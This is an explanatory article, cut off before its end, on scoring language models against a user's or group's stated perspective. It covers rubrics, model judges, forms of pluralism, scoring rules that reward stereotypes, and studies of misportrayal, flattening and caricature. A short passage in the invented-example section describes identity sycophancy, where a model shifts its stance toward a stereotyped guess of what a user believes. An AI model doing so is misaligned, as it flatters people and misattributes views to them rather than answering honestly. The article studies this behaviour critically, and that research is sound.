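# Scoring language models from a user's stated perspective, and the risk of rewarding stereotypes

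## What it means to score a model from a user's perspective

Persona-conditioned evaluation means scoring a language model's answer against the perspective or identity of a specified user or group. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text in reply to a written prompt. The persona is the description of the user or group, which can range from a single word ("conservative") to a page of biography. Developers run these evaluations to find out whether an assistant can serve people who do not share its usual outlook. Some social scientists hope to use models in place of survey respondents, and they need to know whether the models' answers resemble those of the people they stand in for.

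When a language model is scored from a user's perspective, the right answer depends on whose perspective is used. Many other tests, such as arithmetic problems, have an answer key, but this kind of scoring can't begin until someone describes the perspective. If that description is a stereotype, a model can score well by repeating it.

### Rubrics and model judges

A rubric is a set of written criteria for grading an answer. The idea comes from education, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) of how researchers now apply rubrics to language models. They say the criteria should be explicit, separate from one another, and checkable, so that another grader could reach the same verdict. Rubrics also differ in how finely they divide the grading. A holistic rubric gives an answer one overall mark. An analytic rubric gives separate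 marks for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no checks, such as whether an answer about the minimum wage mentions small employers.

An evaluation may contain thousands of long answers, so researchers often use a second language model, called a model judge, to grade them. The judge may pick the better of two answers or rate a single answer on a numeric scale. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer practice in which the judge makes a yes-or-no judgment on each criterion of a rubric. The judge then doesn't have to distinguish a 6 from a 7, and each question can have its own criteria.

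None of this settles which criteria to write down. For some questions the choice is easy. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call an answer "correct" if evidence conclusively verifies it or if the overwhelming majority of people, across various backgrounds, would agree with it. They call an answer "reasonable" if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A question with a correct answer can have one rubric for everybody. A question with several reasonable answers cannot, at least for the part of the answer that takes a position. (One rubric can still check the facts and the arithmetic.)

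Suppose the question is whether a city should close more streets to cars. A criterion that rewards recommending closure penalises everyone who reasonably disagrees. Averaging many people's ratings does not help much, because an answer that half the raters love and half detest can get the same average as one they all find mediocre. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer. Sorensen and colleagues argue that it has the same problem, because it fits the model to an average preference and treats the variation among people as noise. A rubric that rewards covering both sides avoids the problem, and may be the best policy for a question from an anonymous user. But if a user asks for the strongest libertarian case, that rubric marks down the answer she wanted.

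Agreement between judges is weak evidence that a universal rubric uses the right criteria. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that model judges agreed at close to chance level when each wrote its own rubric, and that most of the agreement appeared once the researchers imposed a common structure. Giving the judges more domain knowledge raised their agreement in codified fields such as education and lowered it in literature. The experiment concerned general answer quality and did not involve personas, but the literature result is what one would expect if the judges were applying different legitimate standards and not just making errors.

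People can interpret the same rubric differently. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a coauthor who had not worked directly with the community participants tried to apply the rubrics that came out of that work. Lacking the context, this coauthor thought one criterion forbade any embellishment, but the other annotator interpreted it differently. So a rubric written from a group's perspective can still produce scores that reflect an outsider's perspective if an outsider applies it.

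### Three places where an identity can enter

An evaluator can ask a model to answer as a member of a group. *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) is a benchmark of political statements to which a model must reply "Agree", "Disagree" or "Neutral". One version of the prompt begins "You are" and names a politician, for example Friedrich Merz as leader of the conservative group in the German parliament. The evaluator then checks whether the model's replies match the positions of that politician's party.

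In another arrangement, the model answers a user who has stated an identity. The same benchmark has a version in which the prompt begins "I am" and names the same politician. This prompt describes the user without asking the model to play a role, and the evaluator checks whether the description changes the model's answers.

The identity can also enter at the scoring stage, when a judge scores responses on the user's behalf. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, study judges that receive a persona and must say what that person would prefer. In an invented example, the prompt describes a retired nurse who attends church every week and asks the judge which of two answers about school funding she would like better. A judge can also rate a single response. In one test in *APM* (2026), a judge rates from 1 to 10 how well a response fits a persona from a ready-made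 American collection.

The distinction matters because the same change in an answer can be a success in one case and a fault in another. If a model moves toward the conservative party's positions after "You are Friedrich Merz", it has followed the prompt. If it makes the same move after "I am Friedrich Merz", its answer may reflect a stereotype of what conservatives want to hear. *GermanPartiesQA* reports that the two prompts influenced the models' replies in similar ways, so an evaluator could not tell from the replies alone which prompt produced them. When the persona is given to the judge instead, the same answer can get a different score because the judge is rating it for a different reader.

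The arrangements can also occur together. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) run tests in which the model has one political persona and the user has another. A model playing a left-wing character may advise a religious conservative, and an evaluator then has to decide which of the two identities the answer should follow.

### Three forms of pluralism

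Whether an answer is good depends on how one wants a model to handle disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims, called Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) applies all three to a hypothetical version of the question about car-free streets, which makes the differences easy to see.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, political scientists' term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question x, the window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers, and a model is Overton-pluralistic if its reply presents the whole set. For a question about car-free streets, the reply would cover expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and keeping current access for cars. Deciding which answers belong in the window is difficult, and a poor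 choice produces false balance.

Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to answer from a requested perspective. Given a question and an attribute, such as a culture, a political school or a single value, the model has to produce a response that "faithfully reflects" the attribute, meaning that the response is consistent with it or follows from it. In the streets example, the attribute is putting access for people with limited mobility first, and the answer passes if it explains that priority and follows it coherently.

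A model has distributional pluralism with respect to a population if it is as likely to give each answer as a random member of that population. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model's answers over many runs should fall in about the same shares. This suits a simulated opinion poll better than an advice service, where a common but harmful opinion would turn up as often as it does among the public.

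Persona-conditioned evaluation falls under the steerable form, and it needs a dataset with more structure than an ordinary test. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of moral questions, each with several candidate responses. Every response is labelled for six moral concerns, such as care and authority. The evaluator sets a target profile and counts the response closest to it as correct, so the correct response may change with the profile. With seven possible levels for each concern, the dataset allows 117,649 complete profiles.

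Researchers disagree about whether tailoring answers to one individual falls under the same heading. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes it because the model steers to the values of a particular user. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, because predicting what one person prefers does not show that a system represents the disagreement in a population. The distinction matters for scoring because an individual can tell the evaluator which answer she prefers, but a group whose members differ has no single preference to report.

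Steering a model toward a group is harder to score than steering it toward a doctrine. A strict ethical theory may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, as Sorensen and colleagues point out, but a population may remain divided on it. A steerable evaluation with a group persona therefore needs data on how the group's answers are distributed, as a distributional evaluation does. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broadly defined attributes carry a risk of stereotyping.

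Steerability and fidelity are easy to confuse. Steerability is how far a model's answers change when a prompt asks it to take a perspective. Fidelity is how closely the changed answers match independent evidence about the people who hold that perspective. This evidence, called the human reference, may be survey answers, free-text answers or ratings from real people. A model can be very steerable and have poor fidelity, for example if the word "rural" changes its answers a lot, but few rural people hold the resulting opinions. Wu and Bodhwani use fidelity as the criterion for steerable pluralism, so a changed answer is not enough.

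### An invented example

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, 60% of group A and 40% of group B answer yes to a yes-or-no policy question. When the prompt contains no persona, the model answers yes half the time, which is its default answer.

The groups lean in opposite directions, but only 20 percentage points separate them, and four in ten members of A side with the majority of B. If the two groups are the same size and make up the whole population, the population splits evenly, so the default answer matches the population exactly but is off by 10 points for each group. A model with perfect fidelity would say yes 60% of the time when answering as members of A and 40% when answering as members of B.

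One way a model could go wrong is flattening, the loss of variety among members of one group. A model that always answers yes for A leaves out the four in ten who say no. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, use the word in this sense. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, use it for the loss of differences between countries, which in the example would correspond to a model that answers yes half the time for both A and B.

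Caricature exaggerates what distinguishes a group. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) apply the term to free text and add that a persona may legitimately change an answer without making it a caricature. In survey answers, caricature appears as a larger gap between groups than exists among real people, say 90% yes for A and 10% for B. The two senses of flattening can be confused here. If the real groups differ by 20 points, a model that always answers yes for A and no for B flattens each group internally, but it also stretches the difference between them to 100 points, which Chae and colleagues would count as the opposite of flattening.

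Misportrayal means that the answers resemble what outsiders say about a group more than what its members say about themselves. Percentages may not reveal it, because a model could answer yes exactly 60% of the time for group A and still give reasons that only outsiders would attribute to the group's members.

Identity sycophancy is a shift in the model's stance toward what it assumes a user believes, based on the user's stated identity, when the user has given no opinion. According to Fu and colleagues, the model infers a stance from a stereotype about the identity, then shifts its own stance toward that one. In the example, the model normally says yes to the policy half the time, but only 20% of the time when a user mentions belonging to group B and asks for the model's view. A fall to 40% would match group B's actual opinion, but it would still be a shift toward a guess about this user,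 who may well be among the 40% of B who say yes.

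## What the scoring rule counts as a right answer

The 60/40 example gave the human figures at the start, so it was easy to see which model was faithful. The designer of a real benchmark has to choose a target, which is what the evaluator compares the model's answer with. Designers have used at least five kinds of target. The same models can rank in opposite orders under different targets, and on the 60/40 question, a model that never answers "no" as a member of group A gets the top score under some of them.

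### A preference level written into the rubric

A target can be as narrow as one user's taste in explanations. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PREFDISCO*, took problems from ten existing benchmarks of mathematics, science and social reasoning and paired them with invented users. Each pairing has its own list of preferences. A preference j has a value vⱼ, such as how much jargon the user likes, and a weight wⱼ for how much she cares about it. The weights add up to 1. A model judge gives the response r a mark gⱼ from 1 to 5 on each preference, and the overall score is the weighted sum:

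PrefAlign(r) = Σ wⱼ · gⱼ(r, vⱼ)

The criterion states the user's level. In a sample criterion named "Comfort with Linear Algebra", the user is at level 3. A response scores 5 if its terminology and assumed background suit that level, and 1 if they are so far above or below it that the user would find the response inaccessible or patronising. Li and colleagues check separately whether the solution is correct.

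One of the invented users is Le Thi Lan, a 70-year-old designer of traditional flower arrangements in Hanoi, who needs help with a word problem about students at a party. Her profile lists 23 preferences, including step-by-step structure and "Gardening Growth Analogies". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, solved the problem correctly both with and without her profile. Without it, the model used ordinary algebra and scored 2.82. When the prompt included the full profile, it greeted her in Vietnamese, compared the students to flowers in a bouquet, and scored 4.06.

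Whether the second answer is better depends on whether Lan wants flowers in her algebra, and the researchers did not ask any florists. The prompts that Li and colleagues publish show that a language model received her age, job, city, hobbies and personality, and proposed what such a person would want from an explanation. A model also set the levels. At a different step, three graduate students judged which kinds of preference were relevant for 20 problems. So part of the score may measure how well one model reproduces another model's idea of an elderly Vietnamese florist. A rough calculation from the published marks and weights shows that about 70% of the gain from 2.82 to 4.06 comes from eight criteria that deal with analogies, stories, her work, her community and her culture. On the criterion "Cultural Context", the judge gave the plain answer the lowest mark because it contained no reference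 to her Vietnamese heritage, though this criterion carries only about 1% of the weight.

In the main experiment, the models had to discover the preferences by asking questions. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task, they scored lower this way than with a generic answer. With Lan, the model asked whether she wanted the solution step by step, then used its second question to ask about the wording of the problem, and its score fell to 2.56. Asking is a sensible way to avoid guessing from identity, but the simulated user answers from the same invented profile, so its answers can't show that the profile is wrong.

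Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for sycophancy or excessive personalisation. The preferences in their study concern how to communicate, not opinions, which limits the harm from a wrong profile. The user gets a response she doesn't want, but the error doesn't attribute political views to her.

### A value that supports or opposes an action

A designer can also tie the right answer to a value instead of a user. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, connected about 31,000 human-written situations to 218,000 values, rights and duties. In one situation, "Telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, use the dataset to test steering. They give a model a situation and one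 value, and the model must choose between "supports", "opposes" and "neither".

The item names no group of people, so a model can't get it right by guessing what a group thinks. But the evaluator needs an agreed account of what each value implies, and that account came mostly from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, which produced the values and the labels. Sorensen and colleagues had crowd workers check a tenth of the dataset, and all three annotators marked the label as correct in 87% of cases. Zhang and colleagues describe the dataset's written justifications as human work, but according to the original paper, GPT-4 generated those too.

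People who share a value may still disagree about what follows from it. In one published example, a model trained on the dataset assessed honking ten times at a driver who had cut in, and it labelled "Safety" as supporting the honking, perhaps because a horn is a warning. Someone else who cares about safety might oppose the honking because it could provoke a fight at 60 miles an hour. The dataset has a label for values whose bearing depends on context, but it helps only where GPT-4 identified the ambiguity. Elsewhere, a model can be marked wrong for a reasonable reading of the value.

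### Moral scores attached to candidate answers

The steerable benchmark of Adams and colleagues, in which the right answer is the response closest to a moral profile, takes its scores from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a 2022 collection of questions from the AskReddit forum with chatbot replies. Three crowd workers annotated each reply. Each worker supplied a moral rule of thumb that bears on the reply, named the concerns behind the rule, and marked whether the reply agreed with it. For a given concern, Adams and colleagues count +1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement and 0 if the concern doesn't apply or the reply is neutral. They add up the three numbers and rescale the sum to run from 0 to 1:

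score = (sum + 3) / 6

In one item, someone asks how to force a husband to make friends, and whether to threaten him with a break-up. One reply recommends telling him the relationship is over. It conflicts with two rules about care, one on patience with loved ones and one on emotional manipulation, so its sum is −2 and its care score is about 0.17. The other reply recommends a serious conversation, which agrees with one rule about care and scores about 0.67. The right answer is the reply whose score is closer to the target, so it is the conversation if the target for care is 1 and the break-up if the target is 0. When the profile includes several concerns, the evaluator uses the straight-line distance between a reply's scores and the profile's targets.

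The benchmark defines a low care score as a response that demonstrates harm, and it gives 0.5 to a reply that has nothing to do with care. A target of 0 therefore means harm, though it can easily be mistaken for indifference to care. Many people put respect for authority ahead of care without wanting anyone hurt. If an evaluator represents them with a care score of 0, the target is a caricature, and a model will lose marks for describing them accurately.

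Across all the moral profiles, Adams and colleagues' method picked the right response about 55% of the time with one small model and 56% with another, not far above random selection. Models that only received the profile in their prompt had particular trouble with the target that sets all six concerns to 0. It's hard to tell how much of the shortfall is due to the models, because the three annotators each supplied their own rule, which makes the answer key noisy.

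### The most common answer in a group

Surveys provide a target based on real people's answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset built from polls by Pew Research, an American survey organisation. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions and the answers of 60 US demographic groups.

Santurkar and colleagues held that these questions have no correct answer, so they compared the model's whole distribution of answers with the group's. They recorded the probability that a model assigned to each option, then calculated the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of that probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to reproduce the group's answers. They divided this by the largest possible distance and subtracted the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1. Suppose everyone in a group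 picks the first option on a four-point scale from "A great deal" to "Not at all". A model that always picks the second option scores 0.67, and a model that always picks the last scores 0. Santurkar and colleagues also warned against treating the dataset as a benchmark to optimise indiscriminately.

In later work on steerable pluralism, Zhang and colleagues use the same questions but reduce each group's distribution of answers to the most common one. One question is whether the government should provide more assistance to people in need, less, or about the same as now. The persona is the single word "Liberal", and the right answer is "Should provide more assistance". During training, a model gets a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, chose the most common answer 53.5% of the time before training and 72.3% after it.

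That is a gain in predicting the most common answer in a poll. But the reward is the same whether 51% or 95% of liberals want more assistance, so the gain doesn't show whether the trained model represents them better. With three options, the most common answer may even be one that most of the group didn't choose, as when the group splits 40%, 35% and 25%.

### Distance moved from the default answer

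The last kind of target involves no people. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) measure how far a prompt can move a model from its default answer along some trait or outlook. To steer a model towards conscientiousness, they put principles in its instructions, such as that it is important to do a thorough job. They then ask whether the model would say, "I take a haphazard approach to tasks rather than being thorough and careful." A "no" counts towards conscientiousness.

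Many such questions give a profile of the model, an estimate of how likely it is to answer in the direction of the trait. Let D be the default profile and S the profile after steering. Let E⁺ be the profile of a model that always answers in the direction of the trait, and E⁻ that of one that always answers against it. With W as the Wasserstein distance, the steerability index in the positive direction is

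γ⁺ = [W(D, E⁺) − W(S, E⁺)] / W(E⁺, E⁻)

The numerator is the distance to the extreme before steering minus the distance after it. The denominator keeps the index between −1 and 1, and a negative value means the model moved the wrong way. The index for the opposite direction swaps the extremes. Miehling and colleagues tested six models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft on 32 dimensions and found them generally easier to push away from a trait than towards it.

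An extreme is a defensible target for a trait like conscientiousness, because a model instructed to be thorough should deny being haphazard every time. But members of a demographic group rarely sit at an extreme, and the formula has no term for their actual positions. Miehling and colleagues present the index as a measure of what prompts can do to a model, and they list caricature among the effects they did not study. The index would become a problem if someone used it to decide which model represents a group best.

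### Why matching the most common answer pays for stereotype

In group A, 60% say yes. Let q be the probability that a model says yes when it answers as a member of A. The most common answer is yes, so the model's expected score against that label is q. A model that always says yes therefore scores 100%, while the faithful model, which says yes 60% of the time, scores 60%.

It is tempting to blame the label and replace it with the answers of real individuals. That isn't enough. Pick a member of A at random, compare her answer with the model's, and count a point if they match. Both say yes with probability 0.6q, and both say no with probability 0.4(1 − q), so the expected score is

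0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The model that always says yes now scores 60%, and the faithful model scores 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%. The score still rises with q until q reaches 1. The faithful model loses points because when it says "no", the person it is matched with would usually have said yes. Better human data can't fix this as long as the evaluator counts matches.

For group B the reverse holds, and the best policy is to say no every time. A developer who selects models by either score will therefore favour the one that most exaggerates the gap between the groups.

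Santurkar and colleagues saw something similar in 2023, on a benchmark with no such selection. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, and they cite this as an example of a model expressing only the dominant view of certain groups. An evaluator who scores by the most common answer would give that model full marks on the question for any group in which most people approved of Biden.

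Using the most common answer as the target is defensible. If somebody asks what most members of A think, "yes" is correct, and a model that says so every time has made no mistake. Zhang and colleagues explicitly define their task as adopting the majority perspective of a demographic. If "Liberal" names a doctrine rather than a group of people, a single answer may also be the faithful one. But the 100% score doesn't support the claim that the model speaks for group A as its members would.

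The table applies several of these scores to the same question, which the model answers yes half the time by default. For the steerability index, each profile is treated as a single probability and the model is steered towards yes.

| Model says yes for group A | Match with most common answer | Match with a random member | OpinionQA's original score | Steerability index | Expected log loss (lower is better) |
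|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (default) | 50% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 60% (faithful) | 60% | 52% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 58% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 100% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.50 | infinite |

Both kinds of matching and the steerability index rank the model that always answers yes highest. The original OpinionQA score and log loss both rank it lowest, but log loss, unlike the OpinionQA score, can be computed directly from individual answers.

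### Scoring rules that reward the true proportion

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an actual outcome into a score. The rule is proper if nobody can expect to do better than by stating the true probability, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. Log loss is strictly proper. If a model states a probability q of yes, its loss is −ln q when the person says yes and −ln(1 − q) when the person says no, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the true share of yes answers is p, the expected loss is

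L(q) = −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q). It is zero only at q = p, negative below that point and positive above it, so the loss is lowest when the stated probability equals the true probability.

With p = 0.6, stating 60% gives an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.92, or about 0.67. Stating 90% gives 0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 2.30, or about 0.98. The exaggerating model has a somewhat lower loss when a member says yes but a much higher one when a member says no, as four in ten do. A model that states 100% has an infinite loss as soon as one member disagrees. An evaluator who finds this too harsh can use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). It is also strictly proper, and its expected values here are 0.24 for a stated 60%, 0.33 for 90% and 0.40 for 100%.

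Counting matches is not a proper scoring rule because the expected score is a straight line in q, which is highest at one end. The best policy is therefore 0 or 100%, unless the group splits exactly in half, in which case every policy does equally well.

Log loss is much better at detecting a model that exaggerates a group's views than one that ignores the persona. The default answer of 50% has an expected loss of 0.69, barely worse than the faithful model's 0.67. On this one question, an evaluator would need roughly 390 people's answers before the expected difference between those two models reached twice its standard error. The same comparison between the 60% and 90% models would need about 32. A benchmark with many questions can pool the evidence, but in a small survey a model that ignores the persona may score nearly as well as one that represents the group.

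The rule also needs the model's probability for each answer. Santurkar and colleagues used the probabilities that the models assigned to the answer letters. When those are hidden, an evaluator can ask the model to estimate the group's split or run the same prompt many times, but the two methods may give different results. Proper scoring therefore suits survey questions, but free text, such as a paragraph of advice, needs other tests because it doesn't provide these probabilities.

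### Evidence about a group and the user's own words

Some of these targets can be used without any facts about groups. If a user says she wants short explanations, or asks for an argument that puts honesty first, her request supplies the perspective. The evaluator still has to judge whether the answer fits her request, and may misread what she meant by "short" or "honesty". But the evaluator doesn't need to know what other women, florists or Vietnamese people prefer, and a survey of them would be a poor reason to overrule her.

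Benchmark designers often fill in the user's part themselves. Li and colleagues use a target that a real user could supply in a few sentences, but its levels are what a model inferred about an invented person. A moral profile in the style of Adams and colleagues has the same weakness if an evaluator derives the six numbers from a label such as "conservative" instead of asking the person. The scoring formula is the same either way, so readers can't tell from the final score whether a preference was stated or assumed.

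A target presented as representing a group needs outside evidence, which can be old or come from the wrong population. OpinionQA, for example, covers only the United States and only English. A strictly proper scoring rule does not correct for these problems, because it rewards a model for matching whatever sample the evaluator has.

Even perfect evidence about a group can't establish what a particular member thinks. Log loss can show that 60% is the right forecast of a group A member's opinion before she gives it, but not that an assistant should use that forecast as its answer to her.

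## How models write when told to speak as a group member

Log loss can't score free text, so to test whether a model writes like the members of a group, an evaluator has to compare its writing with theirs. Wang and colleagues made that comparison with 3,200 people and 16 identities in the United States. For each identity, 100 members of the group answered as themselves, and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The outsiders' answers let the researchers measure misportrayal by checking whether a model writes more like the members or like people imitating them.

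### Members, outsiders and models

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Llama 2 from Meta, and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, a small open model whose developer had removed moralising answers from its training data. In July and August 2023, they told each model to "speak from the perspective of" a member of a given group living in America and collected 100 answers to each question. The groups were defined by race, gender, combinations of the two (such as Black women), age and disability.

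One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two others asked for political views on topics where a large election survey had shown the strongest link between identity and opinion. For the disability identities, these topics were immigration and climate change. In separate annotation tasks, people of different races explained whether they found certain messages offensive, and people of different genders rewrote complaints in a positive way.

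Wang and colleagues deleted words such as "woman" from the answers, so that the label alone couldn't make two texts look alike. They compared the texts with six measures. Two count shared words and word pairs. Two use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The other two use a five-point rating of each answer, for example of how challenging it makes life in America seem.

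With four models and six measures, each identity has 24 comparisons on the "what is it like" question. The models' answers as a White person were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 comparisons for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. The two political questions give 48 comparisons per identity. On those, the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 32 comparisons for a non-binary person, 27 for a person with impaired vision, 27 for a member of Generation Z, 26 for a woman and 15 for a White person.

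For example, when GPT-4 answered a question on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see "the images of crowds at the border". Blind people presumably have opinions about immigration for the same sorts of reasons as everybody else, but a sighted person imitating one may focus on the blindness. Such mistakes can have practical consequences. Wang and colleagues cite research on autism, where relatives and caretakers may advocate medical treatment while autistic people prefer accommodations and less stigma. A simulated autistic respondent that wrote like a caretaker would bias a survey towards treatment.

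All six measures use the same answers, so 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than 23 successes in 24 independent experiments. The counts also don't show how large the differences were. For many identities, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between members and outsiders, so a model that writes slightly more like the outsiders is making only a small error in those cases.

Some of the human answers probably came from language models. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers and estimated how many in each were machine-written. For women, the estimate was none among the members and eight among the outsiders. For non-binary people, it was two and six. Wang and colleagues left these answers in because they found no reliable way to filter them out. This could bias the result, especially on the two measures that match each model answer with the closest human answer, because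 many model answers could be matched with the same few machine-written imitations. The eight sets didn't include White people or people with impaired vision, so the size of the problem for those groups is unknown.

Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal on the annotation tasks. But members and outsiders also differed least on these tasks, and when the two groups agree, a model's answers can't be closer to the outsiders' than to the members'. Wang and colleagues think simulated participants may be acceptable for some annotation work, such as labelling a dataset that would be too expensive to label by hand.

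The evidence for flattening is broader. On every question, all four models gave less varied answers than people did, by nearly all of the four measures used. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three points on the five-point rating scale. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models often wrote about other people ignoring their pronouns. One human participant reported using both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who "qualifies" as non-binary.

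### Two proposed causes

Wang and colleagues trace misportrayal to models' training text, which rarely identifies its author's demographic group. A Black woman who reviews a toaster has no reason to mention her race or gender, so a model can't connect her review with the phrase "Black woman". Text that does contain the phrase is often about Black women, and someone outside the group may well have written it.

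This explanation fits the results fairly well. White Americans seldom remark on their own race, so other people may have written much of the text about being White. Other people also often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. The explanation remains a hypothesis, though, because Wang and colleagues did not trace any answers back to training text.

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the training objective. A language model learns by predicting the next word, and a formula called cross-entropy penalises it for assigning a low probability to the word that actually follows. They argue that this rewards the more likely output and discourages a wide range of answers.

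Cross-entropy is log loss applied to words, so it doesn't reward a model for leaving out less common answers. If 40% of the relevant texts are against a policy, a model that has learned them perfectly will write against it 40% of the time.

So the objective alone doesn't explain why the models favour the most common answer. Texts naming an identity may be narrower than what its members write in general, in which case flattening and misportrayal share a cause. Another possible cause is the further training that developers use to make a chat model helpful and inoffensive. Wang and colleagues suspect that this training made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 especially flat. Their experiment can't separate the explanations, because developers had tuned all four models for conversation.

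The cause affects how well the results apply to later models. Wang and colleagues expect both faults to persist as long as developers train on online text in the same way. If the tuning that follows causes much of the flattening, a different tuning method might reduce it even with the same training text.

### Names and temperature

If models misportray groups because text often doesn't identify who wrote it, using a name in the prompt should help, since people's names often appear beside what they write. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing phrases such as "a Black man" with names such as "Darnell Pierre". They used eight names, two each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The answers for Black men and Black women often moved closer to what members of those groups had written, though not all the way, and Llama 2 was an exception for Black men. Names helped less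 for White men and White women.

The instruction also changed, from speaking from a perspective to speaking "exactly like" the named person, so the name may not account for all of the improvement. A separate check found that rewording the prompt made little difference except with GPT-3.5, but it covered only one identity and one question. Using names also can't work for some of the groups that most need a remedy, because a name doesn't show that someone has impaired vision and is a poor guide to whether someone is non-binary.

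For flattening, Wang and colleagues tried raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. If a word has probability p at a temperature of 1, its weight at temperature T is

p^(1/T)

and dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the new probabilities. Suppose the likeliest next word has a probability of 90%, a sensible alternative has 9.9%, and 10,000 nonsensical words share the remaining 0.1% equally. At a temperature of 1.4, the sensible alternative rises to about 16%, but the nonsense rises to about 8%, or one word in twelve.

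GPT-4 behaved similarly. Wang and colleagues tried temperatures of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The variety of words reached the human level only at 1.4, where the answers became incoherent, and the other three measures still fell short. A higher temperature randomises words, but the missing variety is in people's opinions and experiences.

Choosing a better mix of personas doesn't solve these problems either. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) discusses a method by Hu and colleagues that reweights a collection of written personas until their personality traits resemble those of a worldwide human sample. The method reduced the distance to that sample by about 32% compared with the best earlier collection, but *Mind the Gaps* says it doesn't address misportrayal or flattening.

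### How CoMPosT measures caricature

Wang and colleagues tested whether the identity in the prompt affected the answers, and found that the models exaggerated the differences between identities even more than the outsiders' imitations did. GPT-4 opened answers with phrases such as "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey" when told to speak as a Black woman, and with "Hey buddy" when told to speak as a White man.

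Cheng and colleagues designed CoMPosT to measure this kind of exaggeration without collecting any human answers. The name stands for context, model, persona and topic, which together define a simulation. Suppose the context is an online forum, the persona is a nonbinary person and the topic is how to dress for a funeral. The evaluator has the model write 100 comments on that topic as a nonbinary person, then scores them.

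The method also needs two sets of texts for comparison. The model writes the default-persona texts in response to a prompt for comments on funeral dress by "a person", with no identity given. These show how it writes about the topic. It writes the default-topic texts in response to a prompt for comments by a nonbinary person, with no topic given. These show what it writes from the identity alone.

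The next step tests for individuation, or whether the persona makes a recognisable difference to the texts. The evaluator converts the texts into embeddings and trains a classifier on 80% of them to distinguish the scored texts from the default-persona texts. The individuation score is the classifier's accuracy on the remaining 20%. Accuracy of about 50% is no better than chance, so the persona has had no detectable effect and the texts can't be caricatures. High accuracy shows that the persona changed the texts, but it doesn't prove that they are caricatures.

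To measure exaggeration, the evaluator finds the words that are significantly more frequent in one comparison set than in the other. In the funeral example, the persona words include "gender", "identity" and "binary", and the topic words include "funeral", "dress" and "dark". Each word gets an embedding averaged over the sentences in which it appears. The persona-topic axis V is the average for the persona words minus the average for the topic words:

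V = mean(persona words) − mean(topic words)

The axis points away from the topic and towards the persona. Cosine similarity measures how closely a text's embedding points in the same direction, from −1 for the opposite direction to 1 for the same one. Let c be the average similarity for the scored texts, cₜ the average for the default-persona texts, and cₚ the average for the default-topic texts. The exaggeration score is

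(c − cₜ) / (cₚ − cₜ)

The score is 0 when the comments are as close to the topic as those of an unspecified person, and 1 when they resemble what the model writes for the persona without a topic. With invented values of −0.2 for cₜ, 0.4 for cₚ and 0.1 for c, the score is 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5, which means the persona has moved the comments halfway from the topic to the identity.

### What GPT-4 exaggerated

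Cheng and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4 with 15 personas, including the neutral "person". In the forum setting they used 30 pairs of topics, each with a general and a more specific version. In an interview setting they used 30 contentious survey questions without their answer options.

The classifier distinguished every persona from the default better than chance, and in the interviews its average accuracy was above 95% for every persona. Individuation therefore couldn't show which personas were worse. The two steps gave different rankings in a smaller test with simulated Twitter posts. The classifier identified posts by Democrats more accurately than posts by Republicans (94% against 88%), but the Republican posts had higher exaggeration scores.

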